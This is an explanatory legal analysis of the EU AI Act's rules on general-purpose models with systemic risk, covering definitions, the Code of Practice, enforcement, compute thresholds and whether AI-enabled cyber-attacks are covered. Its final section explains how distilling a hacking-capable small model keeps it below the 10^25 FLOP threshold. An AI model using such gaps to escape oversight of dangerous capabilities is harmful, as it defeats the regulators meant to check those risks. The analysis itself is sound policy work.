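# Systemic risk from general-purpose AI models in EU law, and whether it covers AI-enabled cyber-attacks

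## What are the EU rules on general-purpose AI, and who enforces them?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), officially Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and, as a regulation, binds companies directly in every member state. Most of it covers AI products and their uses, such as recruitment software or face recognition. A shorter part, Chapter V (Articles 51 to 56), puts duties on the companies that make the large models underneath many of those products. Some of these companies have extra duties because their models may carry "systemic risk", a legal term that roughly means large-scale harm stemming from the abilities of the most advanced models. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, supervises the companies through its AI Office and has had the power to fine them since 2 August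 2026.

### Models, systems and providers

The AI Act treats a model as a component of an AI system. The European Commission's FAQ on the Act relies on recital 97, under which a model becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. OpenAI's GPT models are models in this sense, and ChatGPT, the app people use to access them, is a system. An AI agent (software that takes actions, such as calling other programs, as well as producing text) will typically be a system containing at least one general-purpose model. The Commission therefore applies the existing rules for models and systems to agents rather than treating them as a separate category.

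A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different products (Article 3(63)). Large language models are the standard example. A chess engine does not qualify because it can only play chess.

The Act classifies the risks of AI systems and AI models separately, using terms that are easy to confuse. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview sets out four risk levels for systems, from banned practices down to minimal risk, based mostly on what the system is for. "High-risk" is one of these levels, while "systemic risk" applies to models and depends on what the model can do. A harmless writing aid can therefore use a model with systemic risk, and a high-risk tool for sorting job applications can use a small model that Chapter V does not cover.

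The duties in Chapter V fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. They apply wherever the provider is based. "Placing on the market" means supplying the model in the EU for the first time in the course of business, paid or free, so releasing a model for free download can count. A firm that buys its staff licences for a model already on sale is not a provider. A firm that adapts someone else's model is usually not one either. The Commission treats the adapter as a new provider only if the adaptation significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rule of thumb is that the adaptation must use more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The Commission says few adaptations are currently that large.

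The legal definition of systemic risk refers to the "value chain", which extends beyond the provider but is not defined in Article 3. Suppose a laboratory sells access to a model, a software firm builds a coding assistant on it, and a bank's programmers use the assistant. The laboratory is the provider of the model. The software firm is a "downstream provider", the provider of a system that contains a model, and the bank is a "deployer", an organisation that uses a system professionally. Chapter V imposes duties only on the laboratory, so a criminal who uses the assistant to attack a network breaks criminal law but not Chapter V. The firm and the bank may have duties under the rules for AI systems.

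### Two levels of duty

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. Its current wording is in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a version of the Act with the latest changes marked. Providers must keep technical documentation ready for the authorities, give downstream providers enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limits, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Providers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it (Article 54). These duties are mostly administrative and do not address dangerous capabilities. Providers of free and open-source models with public parameters do not have to prepare the documentation or appoint a representative, but they must still adopt the copyright policy and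 publish the training summary.

That exemption disappears once a model counts as one with systemic risk, a status that depends mainly on how much computation went into its training. The provider then has four more duties under Article 55:

1. It must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to draw harmful behaviour out of the model.
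2. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level that may stem from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use.
3. It must keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office without undue delay.
4. It must give the model and its physical infrastructure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection.

Only the fourth duty mentions cybersecurity, and it concerns attacks *on* the model, such as theft of its parameters. Any obligation to plan for attacks carried out *with* the model would fall under the second duty, and depends on what "systemic risk" covers. Under recital 114, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya prints beside the article, the Article 55 duties apply whether the provider offers the model on its own or inside a system or product, so how the attacker got the model does not determine whether the provider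 has this obligation.

### Which texts bind

Article 55's requirement to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" does not specify which risks to look for, how to test for them, or when a risk is low enough. Several other texts provide this detail, and some carry more weight than others.

The articles and annexes are the law. The recitals, which come before them, are numbered paragraphs in which the legislators explain their reasons. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (case C-162/97, 1998) that a preamble has no binding legal force and that nobody can rely on it to depart from the actual provisions. In *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (case C-136/04, 2005), the Court added that nobody can use it to interpret those provisions in a way clearly contrary to their wording. Within those limits, authorities and courts interpret the articles in light of the recitals, as the independent guide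 *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* also notes. A recital can therefore help settle what a vague phrase covers, but it cannot create a duty that the articles lack. This matters particularly for cyber-attacks because the legislators mentioned offensive cyber capabilities in a recital but not in Chapter V.

The Commission published its guidelines on general-purpose models on 18 July 2025, according to the Portuguese government's list *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*. The guidelines rank below the Act and explain how the Commission interprets it. They do not bind the courts, and the Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means. But the Commission also enforces the Act, so a provider that ignores the guidelines is relying on the Commission's interpretation being wrong. The Commission can also revise its interpretation, and has warned that its one-third rule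 for adapted models may change as the technology develops.

Thirteen independent experts drew up the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 10 July 2025 (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025). It has three chapters: Transparency, Copyright, and Safety and Security. The last is the most important for cyber-attacks and is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, and the Commission promises them a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. But according to the opening of the Safety and Security Chapter (European Commission, 2025), adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", so the Commission could still find a signatory in breach of Article 55 even if it followed every measure in the chapter.

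Article 55(2) of the Act gives a "presumption of conformity" to providers that follow European harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the EU's standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The presumption means that regulators will assume those providers comply with the law. Providers may rely on a code until such a standard exists, but that is a weaker privilege. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University was therefore mistaken, at least on the wording of the Act, when it described the Code as offering a presumption of conformity.

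A company that refuses to sign the Code has the same duties under Article 55 and must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". In effect, it has to design its own method of compliance and defend it.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July. The regulation is best known for delaying the main rules for high-risk systems, which now start in December 2027 and August 2028. The delay does not apply to general-purpose models. The regulation did not change Articles 51 to 55, the definitions of a general-purpose model and of systemic risk, or the date on which Chapter V began to apply.

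The EU's legislators changed one paragraph of Chapter V, Article 56(6), on codes of practice. Under the old text, reproduced on the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu, the AI Office and the AI Board (a body of member-state representatives) jointly assessed whether a code was adequate. The Commission could then approve the code by a formal legal act and give it "general validity within the Union". Now the Commission makes the assessment, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and can no longer give a code formal approval. The legislators wrote in recital 41 that such approval is not strictly necessary because codes have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity".

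After the edit, there is no longer a procedure for approving a code, but Article 55(2) still requires providers to show alternative means of compliance if they neither adhere to an "approved" code nor comply with a harmonised standard. Read literally, that would make every signatory prove its compliance some other way and leave the Code with little purpose. Recital 41 supports a more sensible reading, in which providers may rely on any code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. The recital cites Article 54(2) for this, a provision about representatives of foreign companies, but the drafters almost certainly meant Article 55(2). The slip probably has no practical consequence, because the first sentence of Article 55(2) lets providers rely on codes without requiring the codes to be approved.

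### Who has signed the Code

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories on 9 September 2026. Seven are large American companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and ServiceNow. The other fourteen are mostly smaller firms: Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, WRITER, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Almawave, Domyn, Bria AI, Dweve, AI Studio Delta and Open Hippo. Elon Musk's xAI is listed separately because it signed only the Safety and Security Chapter. It must show compliance on transparency and copyright by other means.

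The published list of signatories does not show which smaller firms signed up to the Safety and Security Chapter. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on signing, the chapter is optional for providers that neither develop a model with systemic risk nor intend to. xAI's signature explicitly covers the chapter. The chapter is also the part of the Code written with frontier companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in mind.

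Meta and the large Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, are not on the list of signatories. Meta had already announced that it would not sign when the first 26 names were published, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The list has shrunk since April 2026, when the European Commission's page showed 28 names plus xAI, and the page gives no reason. The big American signatories that Euronews named in 2025 were all still listed in September. Signatories meet in a taskforce chaired by the AI Office to keep their application of the Code consistent. The Commission has said it will consider a formal update of the Code at least every two years, and a faster one if large-scale irreversible harm is imminent.

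### Who enforces the rules, and since when

Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce Chapter V, which contains the rules on general-purpose AI models. A national authority in Ireland or Germany therefore cannot bring its own case against a model provider, though it can ask the AI Office to obtain documents it needs. The AI Office has no separate legal identity, because Article 3(47) treats every reference to it as a reference to the Commission.

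National market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems. But under Article 75, which the Digital Omnibus rewrote, the AI Office alone supervises a system when the same company or corporate group makes both the system and the general-purpose model inside it, with exceptions that include systems for critical infrastructure. The AI Office also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The Commission therefore normally supervises both a laboratory's own chatbot and the model inside it. For the coding assistant in the earlier example, the Commission would oversee the model and a national authority would usually oversee the assistant. The Omnibus also entitles the AI Office to "adequate resources" for this work but does not specify an amount.

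The duties in Articles 53 and 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among the Commission's enforcement powers. The Commission said it would use the year before enforcement for technical exchanges with providers, and would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

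A provider that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to make it comply (Article 111(3)). The Commission treats every version that a provider develops from the same large pre-training run, the long first stage of training, as the same model. This grace period can therefore cover a product launched under a new name in 2026. Outsiders often cannot tell whether it does, because that may depend on training details that the company has never published.

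## What does the legal definition of systemic risk say?

The duty in Article 55 to assess and mitigate systemic risks reaches as far as Article 3(65) and no further. That provision is one sentence of about sixty words, printed in full on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, and it is easier to follow in pieces. A systemic risk is a risk that meets all of these conditions:

1. It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models".
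2. It has "a significant impact on the Union market", meaning the EU's single market.
3. The impact is "due to their reach", or else due to "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on at least one of five interests: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.
4. Something (the grammar leaves open what) "can be propagated at scale across the value chain".

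The Act defines "risk" in Article 3(2) and "high-impact capabilities" in Article 3(64). It does not define "value chain", "significant", "reach" or "at scale".

### How the Code restates it

The experts who drafted the Code had to turn this sentence into something a compliance team could work through. In Appendix 1.2 of the Safety and Security Chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, list three essential characteristics of a systemic risk, which follow the Act closely. The risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, it has a significant impact on the Union market, and that impact can spread at scale across the value chain. They then add six "contributing" characteristics:

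| Contributing characteristic | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Capability-dependent | The risk grows as models become more capable, or first appears at the frontier. |
| Reach-dependent | The risk grows as the model's reach grows. |
| High velocity | The harm can arrive faster than anyone can respond to it. |
| Compounding or cascading | The risk can set off other systemic risks or a chain reaction. |
| Difficult or impossible to reverse | The harm lasts, or takes extraordinary effort to undo. |
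| Asymmetric impact | A few people or events can cause harm out of proportion to their number. |

A risk must have all three essential characteristics to count as systemic. It does not need any particular contributing characteristic, and the drafters gave these characteristics no weights, so they mainly help a signatory think through doubtful cases. Capability, reach and the idea of a chain reaction come from recital 110 of the Act. The drafters added speed and irreversibility themselves.

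Under the Code's glossary, the Act's definition of systemic risk prevails over any competing interpretation, and signatories who are in doubt about Appendix 1 must go back to Articles 3(2) and 3(65). A risk with no effect on the Union market is therefore not systemic, even if it is fast and irreversible. Signatories do not have to apply this test to the four risks that the Code explicitly names, because the drafters have already treated those as systemic.

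### Probability, severity and safeguards

Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The Act gives no formula for combining them. Engineers often multiply the two, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing €100 billion counts as much as a certain loss of €100 million. A provider could also give catastrophes more weight than multiplication would. Under either method, a harm can count even if it is unlikely and has never happened.

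The rest of Article 3(65) fits this definition awkwardly, because a probability does not usually have an impact on a market, whereas the harm does once it occurs. "Impact" is most sensibly read as the impact the harm would have, and the words "reasonably foreseeable" support this reading. The Code is also forward-looking. It invokes the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet assess completely, and says signatories should extrapolate from current trends in adoption and research.

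Article 3(2) doesn't specify whether to estimate the probability of harm with or without the provider's safeguards. Legal scholars Philipp Hacker and Lilian Edwards and philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argue for estimating it without them in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), an early draft that compares the AI Act with the EU's law on online platforms. They point out that Article 55 obliges providers to put safeguards in place. If safeguards could also take a risk outside the definition, a provider could cite its filters to escape the duty to have them. The Code is consistent with this view, because signatories must assess the risks of a "model", which the glossary generally defines to include versions with few or no safeguards.

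### Which capabilities are "high-impact"?

High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. In *Regulating Uncertainty* (2025), Samuel Carey, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, calls this definition recursive because it makes high-impact capabilities "higher than what they are now". This slightly overstates the point, since a model only has to match the most advanced ones. But the definition does rank models against each other, so the most advanced would have high-impact capabilities even if every model were harmless, and a dangerous but less advanced model would not have them. Danger is considered only in the rest of Article 3(65).

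The word "recorded" also ties the yardstick to the capabilities people have found in the leading models, so the yardstick is only as reliable as the testing. The legislators knew about this weakness and accept, on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better after its release.

Hacker and colleagues consider a much looser reading, under which weaker models have high-impact capabilities if they "match" the most advanced models in any ability, even a common one such as writing text or drawing pictures. The risks of ordinary text generation, including false statements, would then be specific to high-impact capabilities. They would like a more open definition but think the Act rules this one out, because "high-impact" has to mean more than the everyday effects of generating text. Article 51, on classification, also links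 high-impact capabilities to benchmark results and training computation, which makes sense only if the legislators had unusual abilities in mind.

### Does the bar move with the frontier?

Which models count as "most advanced" depends on the date of the comparison, because leading models are soon overtaken. Under what Hacker and colleagues call the dynamic interpretation, the term means the current leaders, such as the top five in a public chatbot ranking. Under the static interpretation, it means the leaders at a fixed point, such as August 2024, when the Act entered into force, or a level of capability that rises only slightly over time.

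Hacker and colleagues prefer the static interpretation. Under the dynamic one, a provider's obligations could lapse because a competitor had released a better model. Their example is GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which might lose its systemic-risk status within months while the same customers went on using it in the same products. It might also have become less safe in that time, because companies tend to move safety staff and security fixes to newer models. Hacker and colleagues also argue that the dynamic interpretation would make the Act's computation threshold pointless. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the provider of an ageing model could rebut that presumption at once by pointing to the model's successors.

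As Hacker and colleagues acknowledge, the Commission rejects a fixed level of high-impact capabilities in paragraph 38 of its guidelines. The Act gives the Commission some support. Under Article 51, it must amend the thresholds when necessary so that they "reflect the state of the art", and under recital 111 the computation threshold should change over time. This weakens the argument from the threshold, because the threshold is also meant to move. Even if the static interpretation is wrong, the concern about legal certainty remains, because a formal amendment has a date and a published text, while a ranking of models changes whenever somebody releases a new one.

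A bar fixed at the August 2024 level would also be a problem, because small, cheap models would eventually meet it and Article 55 would then burden companies far from the frontier. Raising the bar slightly would only delay this. For now, providers have to plan around the dynamic interpretation, since the Commission enforces the rules.

### "Specific to": caused only by, or increased by?

Suppose that a leading model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, and that two years later a free model running on a laptop can do much the same. More people can now cause the harm. Whether the risk is still systemic depends on how the reading of "specific to" combines with the reading of "most advanced":

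| | "Specific to" means "caused only by" | "Specific to" means "increased by" |
|---|---|---|
| The bar moves (dynamic) | The risk stops being systemic once ordinary models can cause it. | The risk stays systemic while the leading models make it appreciably worse. |
| The bar stays fixed (static) | The risk stays systemic, because the ordinary models have themselves passed the old bar. | The risk stays systemic, and risks that weaker models already posed to a lesser degree can count too. |

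The stronger evidence supports reading the phrase as "increased by". In *Recital 110*, the legislators write that systemic risks "should be understood to increase with model capabilities and model reach". A risk that increases with capability often exists at a lower level in weaker models. Hacker and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the Code, which treats chemical and biological attacks as a systemic risk even though less advanced models also give would-be attackers some help. In their view, it is enough that the risk is significantly higher in the most advanced models.

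However, the Code lists "capability-dependent" as a contributing characteristic, separate from the essential requirement that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. If "specific to" only meant that the risk grows with capability, the extra item would add little. The drafters may have intended a stricter meaning, or the two lists may just overlap. The German text uses "spezifisch", which does not settle the question.

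Because the bar rises as the leading models improve, the "caused only by" reading would drop a risk from the definition just as it became widespread. One argument for this odd result is that Article 55 mostly binds the makers of leading models, and restraining them achieves less once anyone can download an equally dangerous substitute. But by then the leading models will usually have improved too, and can make the same harm easier or worse. The "increased by" reading keeps that extra danger within the definition, which is a good reason to prefer it.

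It also makes the legal answer depend on an empirical question, whether the risk rises with capability. Hacker and colleagues conclude that hallucinations, a model's confident false statements, fall outside the definition because they think this risk does not rise with capability. They cite a test in which GPT-3.5 hallucinated in 40% of cases and the more advanced GPT-4 in 29%. They find mixed evidence on large-scale discrimination, as some open biases shrink in larger models while subtler ones seem to grow. In the body of their draft they conclude that discrimination is a systemic risk, but in the closing pages they suggest that the Act probably excludes it. They also count environmental damage as a systemic risk, because the most advanced models use far more electricity and water. That argument is weak, since a model's electricity use depends on its size and how much people use it, and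 only indirectly on its capabilities.

### Market impact, and whether reach is enough

As Article 3(65) is worded, the risk of a disease outbreak that would kill thousands qualifies as systemic only if the deaths would also have a significant impact on the Union market. Harm to public health or fundamental rights can cause that impact, but it is not enough without it.

Hacker and colleagues object to this condition because discrimination violates people's dignity whether or not it affects a market, and damage to democratic debate is also harmful regardless of its market effects. They suspect that the condition stems from the Act's main legal basis, Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise national laws to support the internal market. But the EU adopted its platform law on the same basis without any such condition, so the treaty did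 not require one.

The condition may exclude very little. Hacker and colleagues, arguing that discrimination is a systemic risk, note that biased hiring keeps qualified people out of jobs, that biased credit scoring cuts businesses off from capital, and that people who expect unfair treatment withdraw from digital markets. If such indirect effects count, almost any harm will affect the market once it is large enough. The adjectives "significant" and "Union" probably matter more. "Significant" sets a minimum size, though the Act gives no figure, and "Union" leaves out harm that stays entirely outside the EU.

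Reach alone can satisfy the market condition. The definition gives two possible causes of market impact, each introduced by "due to", and only one involves the five interests. The German version, printed in Ukrow's (2025) legal commentary on Article 3, *Verordnung der EU über Künstliche Intelligenz (KI-VO)*, has the same structure, with "aufgrund" in both places. Its phrase "deren Reichweite" ("their reach") cannot refer to "Risiko" ("risk"), a neuter singular noun, so it must refer to the models or their capabilities. "Model reach" in recital 110 suggests the models.

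But reach alone does not make a systemic risk. A very popular, harmless model affects the market, but without possible harm there is no "risk" under Article 3(2). The reach route most plausibly adds harms that fit none of the five interests well, such as ordinary commercial losses. For example, thousands of firms might use the same model to write their software and all end up with the same subtle fault. A server outage at the provider would not be enough, because it is unrelated to high-impact capabilities.

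Recital 111 suggests that a model can present systemic risks even without high-impact capabilities, if so many people use it that it significantly affects the internal market. A mediocre model with an enormous user base would meet that test but not the definition in Article 3(65), which requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, however many people use the model. A recital cannot override an article, but Article 51 itself lets the Commission classify a model on the basis of "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to the usual standard. In principle, a model could therefore be classified as having systemic risk without posing any risk that meets the definition.

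The Code of Practice avoids this problem. One of its essential characteristics of systemic risk is a significant impact on the Union market, but it does not require that impact to result from either the models' reach or their actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects, the two routes in the AI Act's definition. The Code lists reach only as a contributing characteristic.

### What has to spread?

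In English, the words "that can be propagated at scale" can describe the risk, the negative effects or the impact. Carey writes of risks spreading through the AI ecosystem, and Hacker and colleagues also treat the risk as what propagates. The Code's drafters applied the words to the impact, writing that "Said impact can be propagated at scale".

The German version supports the Code's reading. Its last clause has a plural verb ("die sich … verbreiten können"), so it cannot refer to the singular "Risiko" (risk). The nearest plural noun is "Auswirkungen", the word for the impact on the market, though "Folgen", the negative effects, is also grammatically possible. The German text does not settle the matter, because the Court of Justice treats all language versions as equally authentic (*CILFIT*, case 283/81, 1982), and another version may support a different reading.

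The condition is easy to meet if only the risk has to spread, because a dangerous ability usually passes from a model into the products built on it, and from there to their users. If the impact has to spread, a provider could argue that a disaster in one place does not qualify, however bad it is.

Taken literally, the impact reading requires the harm itself to spread along the value chain, which would exclude far too much. Even a pandemic would fail this test, because a pathogen spreads from person to person, not from the model's provider to app developers and their customers. Yet the Code treats biological attacks as systemic. A workable version requires only that the harm can arise at many points along the chain because the model is available at many points. This is close to the other reading, that the risk spreads. The two would differ mainly for a harm that only one unusual customer or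 one custom-built product could cause.

### Systemic risk in finance and on online platforms

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk without naming a system, which is odd because the term comes from finance, where it refers to the financial system. Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010, which set up the European Systemic Risk Board after the 2008 financial crisis, defines systemic risk in Article 2(c) as a risk of "disruption in the financial system" with potentially serious consequences for the internal market and the real economy. The typical danger is contagion, in which one bank fails to pay its debts, its creditors then cannot pay theirs, and the defaults spread. A huge loss at a single bank is not systemic if the other banks can carry on.

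The AI Act has no equivalent requirement. A single catastrophe can qualify if its effect on the market is large enough and it meets the other conditions. In the Code, cascading harm is only a contributing characteristic. The AI Act and the financial definition do both share a concern for the internal market. Carey also contrasts well-documented financial crises with the systemic risks of general-purpose models, which he described in 2025 as "speculative" and "diffuse".

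The Digital Services Act of 2022, the EU's law on online platforms, takes a different approach and does not define systemic risk at all. Under Article 34, very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must assess the systemic risks that arise from the design, functioning or use of their services. The article lists four categories:

- the spread of illegal content
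- negative effects on fundamental rights
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being

A platform can be covered without evidence of an impact on the Union market, regardless of how advanced its technology is. Hacker and colleagues think this works better than the AI Act's definition. A platform company knows from the list roughly where to look, and an old service with many users remains covered. Under the AI Act, a model could lose its status even though nothing about it or its users had changed.

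The two laws overlap when a company builds a general-purpose model into a very large platform. Under recital 118 of the AI Act, if the company manages its risks under the platform law, regulators should presume that it has met the corresponding AI Act obligations, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the platform law does not cover.

### Is the term too vague?

Carey argues that the AI Act makes uncertainty a permanent part of the law. Legislators added "systemic risk" late in the negotiations, after ChatGPT had appeared, when nobody knew what harm such models would do. On his account, they used the term as a stand-in for that ignorance. The thresholds measure new models against old ones and do not identify the harms that the law is meant to prevent. Carey describes such rules with the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's phrase "empty formula-like obscurity".

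Carey also warns against basing law on unsettled science. The EU once regulated the mesh of fishing nets to let small fish escape, which was meant to protect stocks. Experts later questioned the practice because taking the large fish left a genetically poorer stock. Carey suggests that regulators of AI models depend on even less settled science.

Carey's other main complaint is that the Act leaves the details to the Code and to providers' own risk assessments, so the companies that create the risk help to decide what counts as one. He expects them to favour risks that they can measure with technical tests. He cites the third draft of the Code, which moved fundamental rights from the risks that every signatory had to assess to a list for "potential consideration".

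The final Code, published the month before his article, only partly supports this. Risks to fundamental rights are one of five types that signatories must consider when they look for systemic risks, but they are not among the four risks that every signatory must treat as systemic. The companies did not write the Code, though they were among more than a thousand interested parties who gave input. However, for risks outside those four, each signatory first decides whether a risk is "significant" enough and can spread "at scale", and the AI Office sees the result afterwards.

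The usual defence of the vague definition is that a fixed list would soon be out of date. Hacker and colleagues call the vagueness of "systemic risk" "strategic conceptual openness", a way for the law to cover technology that changes faster than it does. The AI Act's history supports them. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their uses, and ChatGPT fitted that scheme so badly that the legislators had to add new rules for general-purpose models. Carey gives the same account and accepts that, although loose rules leave companies unsure what to expect, rigid ones fail too because they stop regulators from adapting.

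Legislators can combine a list with an open-ended term, as the platform law does by naming four categories without making the list exhaustive. The Code also names four risks and provides for a search for others, but it cannot amend Article 3(65). Carey finds the definition too vague, while Hacker and colleagues mostly find it too narrow. Both have a point, because they focus on different words. "Significant" and "at scale" leave much to judgement, while "most advanced" and "Union market" could exclude serious harms regardless of anyone's judgement.

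## Which models are treated as having systemic risk?

The Act classifies models by capability rather than proven danger, so its classification rules contain no test of hacking skill. The category of models with systemic risk may therefore include a huge video generator that cannot hack and exclude a small model that is very good at hacking.

Under *Article 51*, a general-purpose model is automatically classified as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning that it roughly matches the leading models. The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can do this on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office.

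The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of computing). A model below this threshold can still have high-impact capabilities, but the Commission or the provider would have to establish this some other way.

### The arithmetic of the threshold

The total amount of computation used in training, or "training compute", usually grows with the size of the model and the amount of data. In an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission gives a common approximation for large language models:

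training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. The 6 arises because training takes about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Two invented models show how this works:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Position |
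|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | 3.6 times the threshold |
| 30 billion | 15 trillion | 2.7 × 10^24 | about a quarter of the threshold |

The larger model resembles Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI training, estimates took 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations to train. The smaller model would need to be trained on about 56 trillion tokens to reach the threshold of 10^25 operations.

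The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many recent models are sparse and use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. The threshold applies to the operations actually performed. A model with 600 billion parameters that uses 40 billion per token would need only about 3.6 × 10^24 operations to train on 15 trillion tokens, which is well below the threshold.

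Providers can also estimate compute from the hardware used, by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed actually achieved. For example, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips would reach 10^25 operations in about 23 days, based on the Commission's figures of 989 trillion operations per second per chip at peak speed and 50% utilisation. An estimate by either method must be accurate to within 30%.

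### What counts as training compute

Under recital 111 of the AI Act, the total training computation includes activities meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. The European Commission interprets this broadly. On its reading, a provider that generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten must count the computation used to generate all 100. If the provider starts from existing model weights, it must also count the computation used to produce them.

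Some computation does not count:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- testing the model, including adversarial testing
- failed experiments that only taught the researchers something
- training a larger "parent" model whose outputs then train a smaller one, a technique called distillation
- training auxiliary models, such as those that score the main model's answers

Computation used after deployment doesn't count either. This matters for hacking because an attacker can make a model more effective by letting it work longer, try many approaches and use outside tools, none of which adds to its training compute.

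The Commission accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy for a model's capabilities, but a provider can calculate it before training starts, when there are no capabilities to test. The Commission must keep the threshold up to date, but it was still 10^25 in the version of the Act dated 27 July 2026.

### Telling the Commission, and arguing for an exception

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition for high-impact capabilities or learning that it will. Since companies plan large training runs in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total training compute before the main run begins. A provider that expects to exceed the threshold must therefore give notice before the model exists, while one that expects to stay below it must keep monitoring its compute. Early notice matters most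 for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the copies after release.

The provider can argue in its notification that its model is an exception. The European Commission recognises two kinds of argument. The provider can try to show that the model is not among the most advanced, for example with benchmark results. Or it can accept that the model has high-impact capabilities but argue that, because of its specific characteristics, it poses no systemic risk. The further the model is above the threshold, the harder it will probably be to make the first argument.

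A provider cannot avoid classification by pointing to safeguards, such as its model's refusal to write malicious software, because the Commission considers the underlying risk still present. These safeguards count later, as part of the provider's efforts to reduce that risk. Hacker and colleagues take the same position on the definition of systemic risk.

The duties apply while the Commission considers the provider's argument. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially. For example, a model that was exempted because its capabilities were weak could lose the exemption if further training made it good at hacking.

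### Designation and Annex XIII

When the Commission designates a model, it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII. According to the copy on the compliance firm Prighter's site, *Annex XIII*, these are the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy, the tools the model can use, and its reach. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the internal market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

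None of these criteria mentions hacking. Autonomy and tool use come closest, because a model that can run programs and pursue a goal over many steps is more useful for attacking a network than one that only answers questions. The European Commission says these factors "can be decisive" for the models behind AI agents.

Evidence that a model is dangerous can start the designation process, though it is not a criterion for designation. Article 52 refers to alerts in which the scientific panel suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level. The panel could issue such an alert about a model's hacking ability, but the Commission would still have to base any designation on Annex XIII.

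The provider's duties start when the Commission informs it of the decision. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, if it has new reasons, and again six months after an unsuccessful request. The Commission can also designate a model that its provider should have notified. The duties then apply from when the model met the condition, and the provider may be fined for not notifying the Commission.

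### Can a small model that is good at hacking be caught?

The model must first be general-purpose. As a rough test, the European Commission asks whether training took more than 10^23 operations and whether the model can generate language, or images or video from text. The 30-billion-parameter model above easily meets both criteria. A model that can competently do only a narrow set of tasks is not general-purpose, however much computation its training took. Among the Commission's examples is a speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 operations. A model that could only find and exploit software flaws would also fall outside Chapter V, so the Commission could not designate it. This gap is probably small, because planning an attack also takes general skill in reading, programming and reasoning.

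Distillation leaves a larger gap. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model generates a trillion tokens of private training material about hacking, and the 30-billion-parameter model is trained on it. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so the material takes about 8 × 10^23 operations to produce. The small model's own training adds 2.7 × 10^24, bringing the total to 3.5 × 10^24, still about a third of the threshold. The 3.6 × 10^25 operations used to train the larger model do not count, even though the small model's skill may come largely from them.

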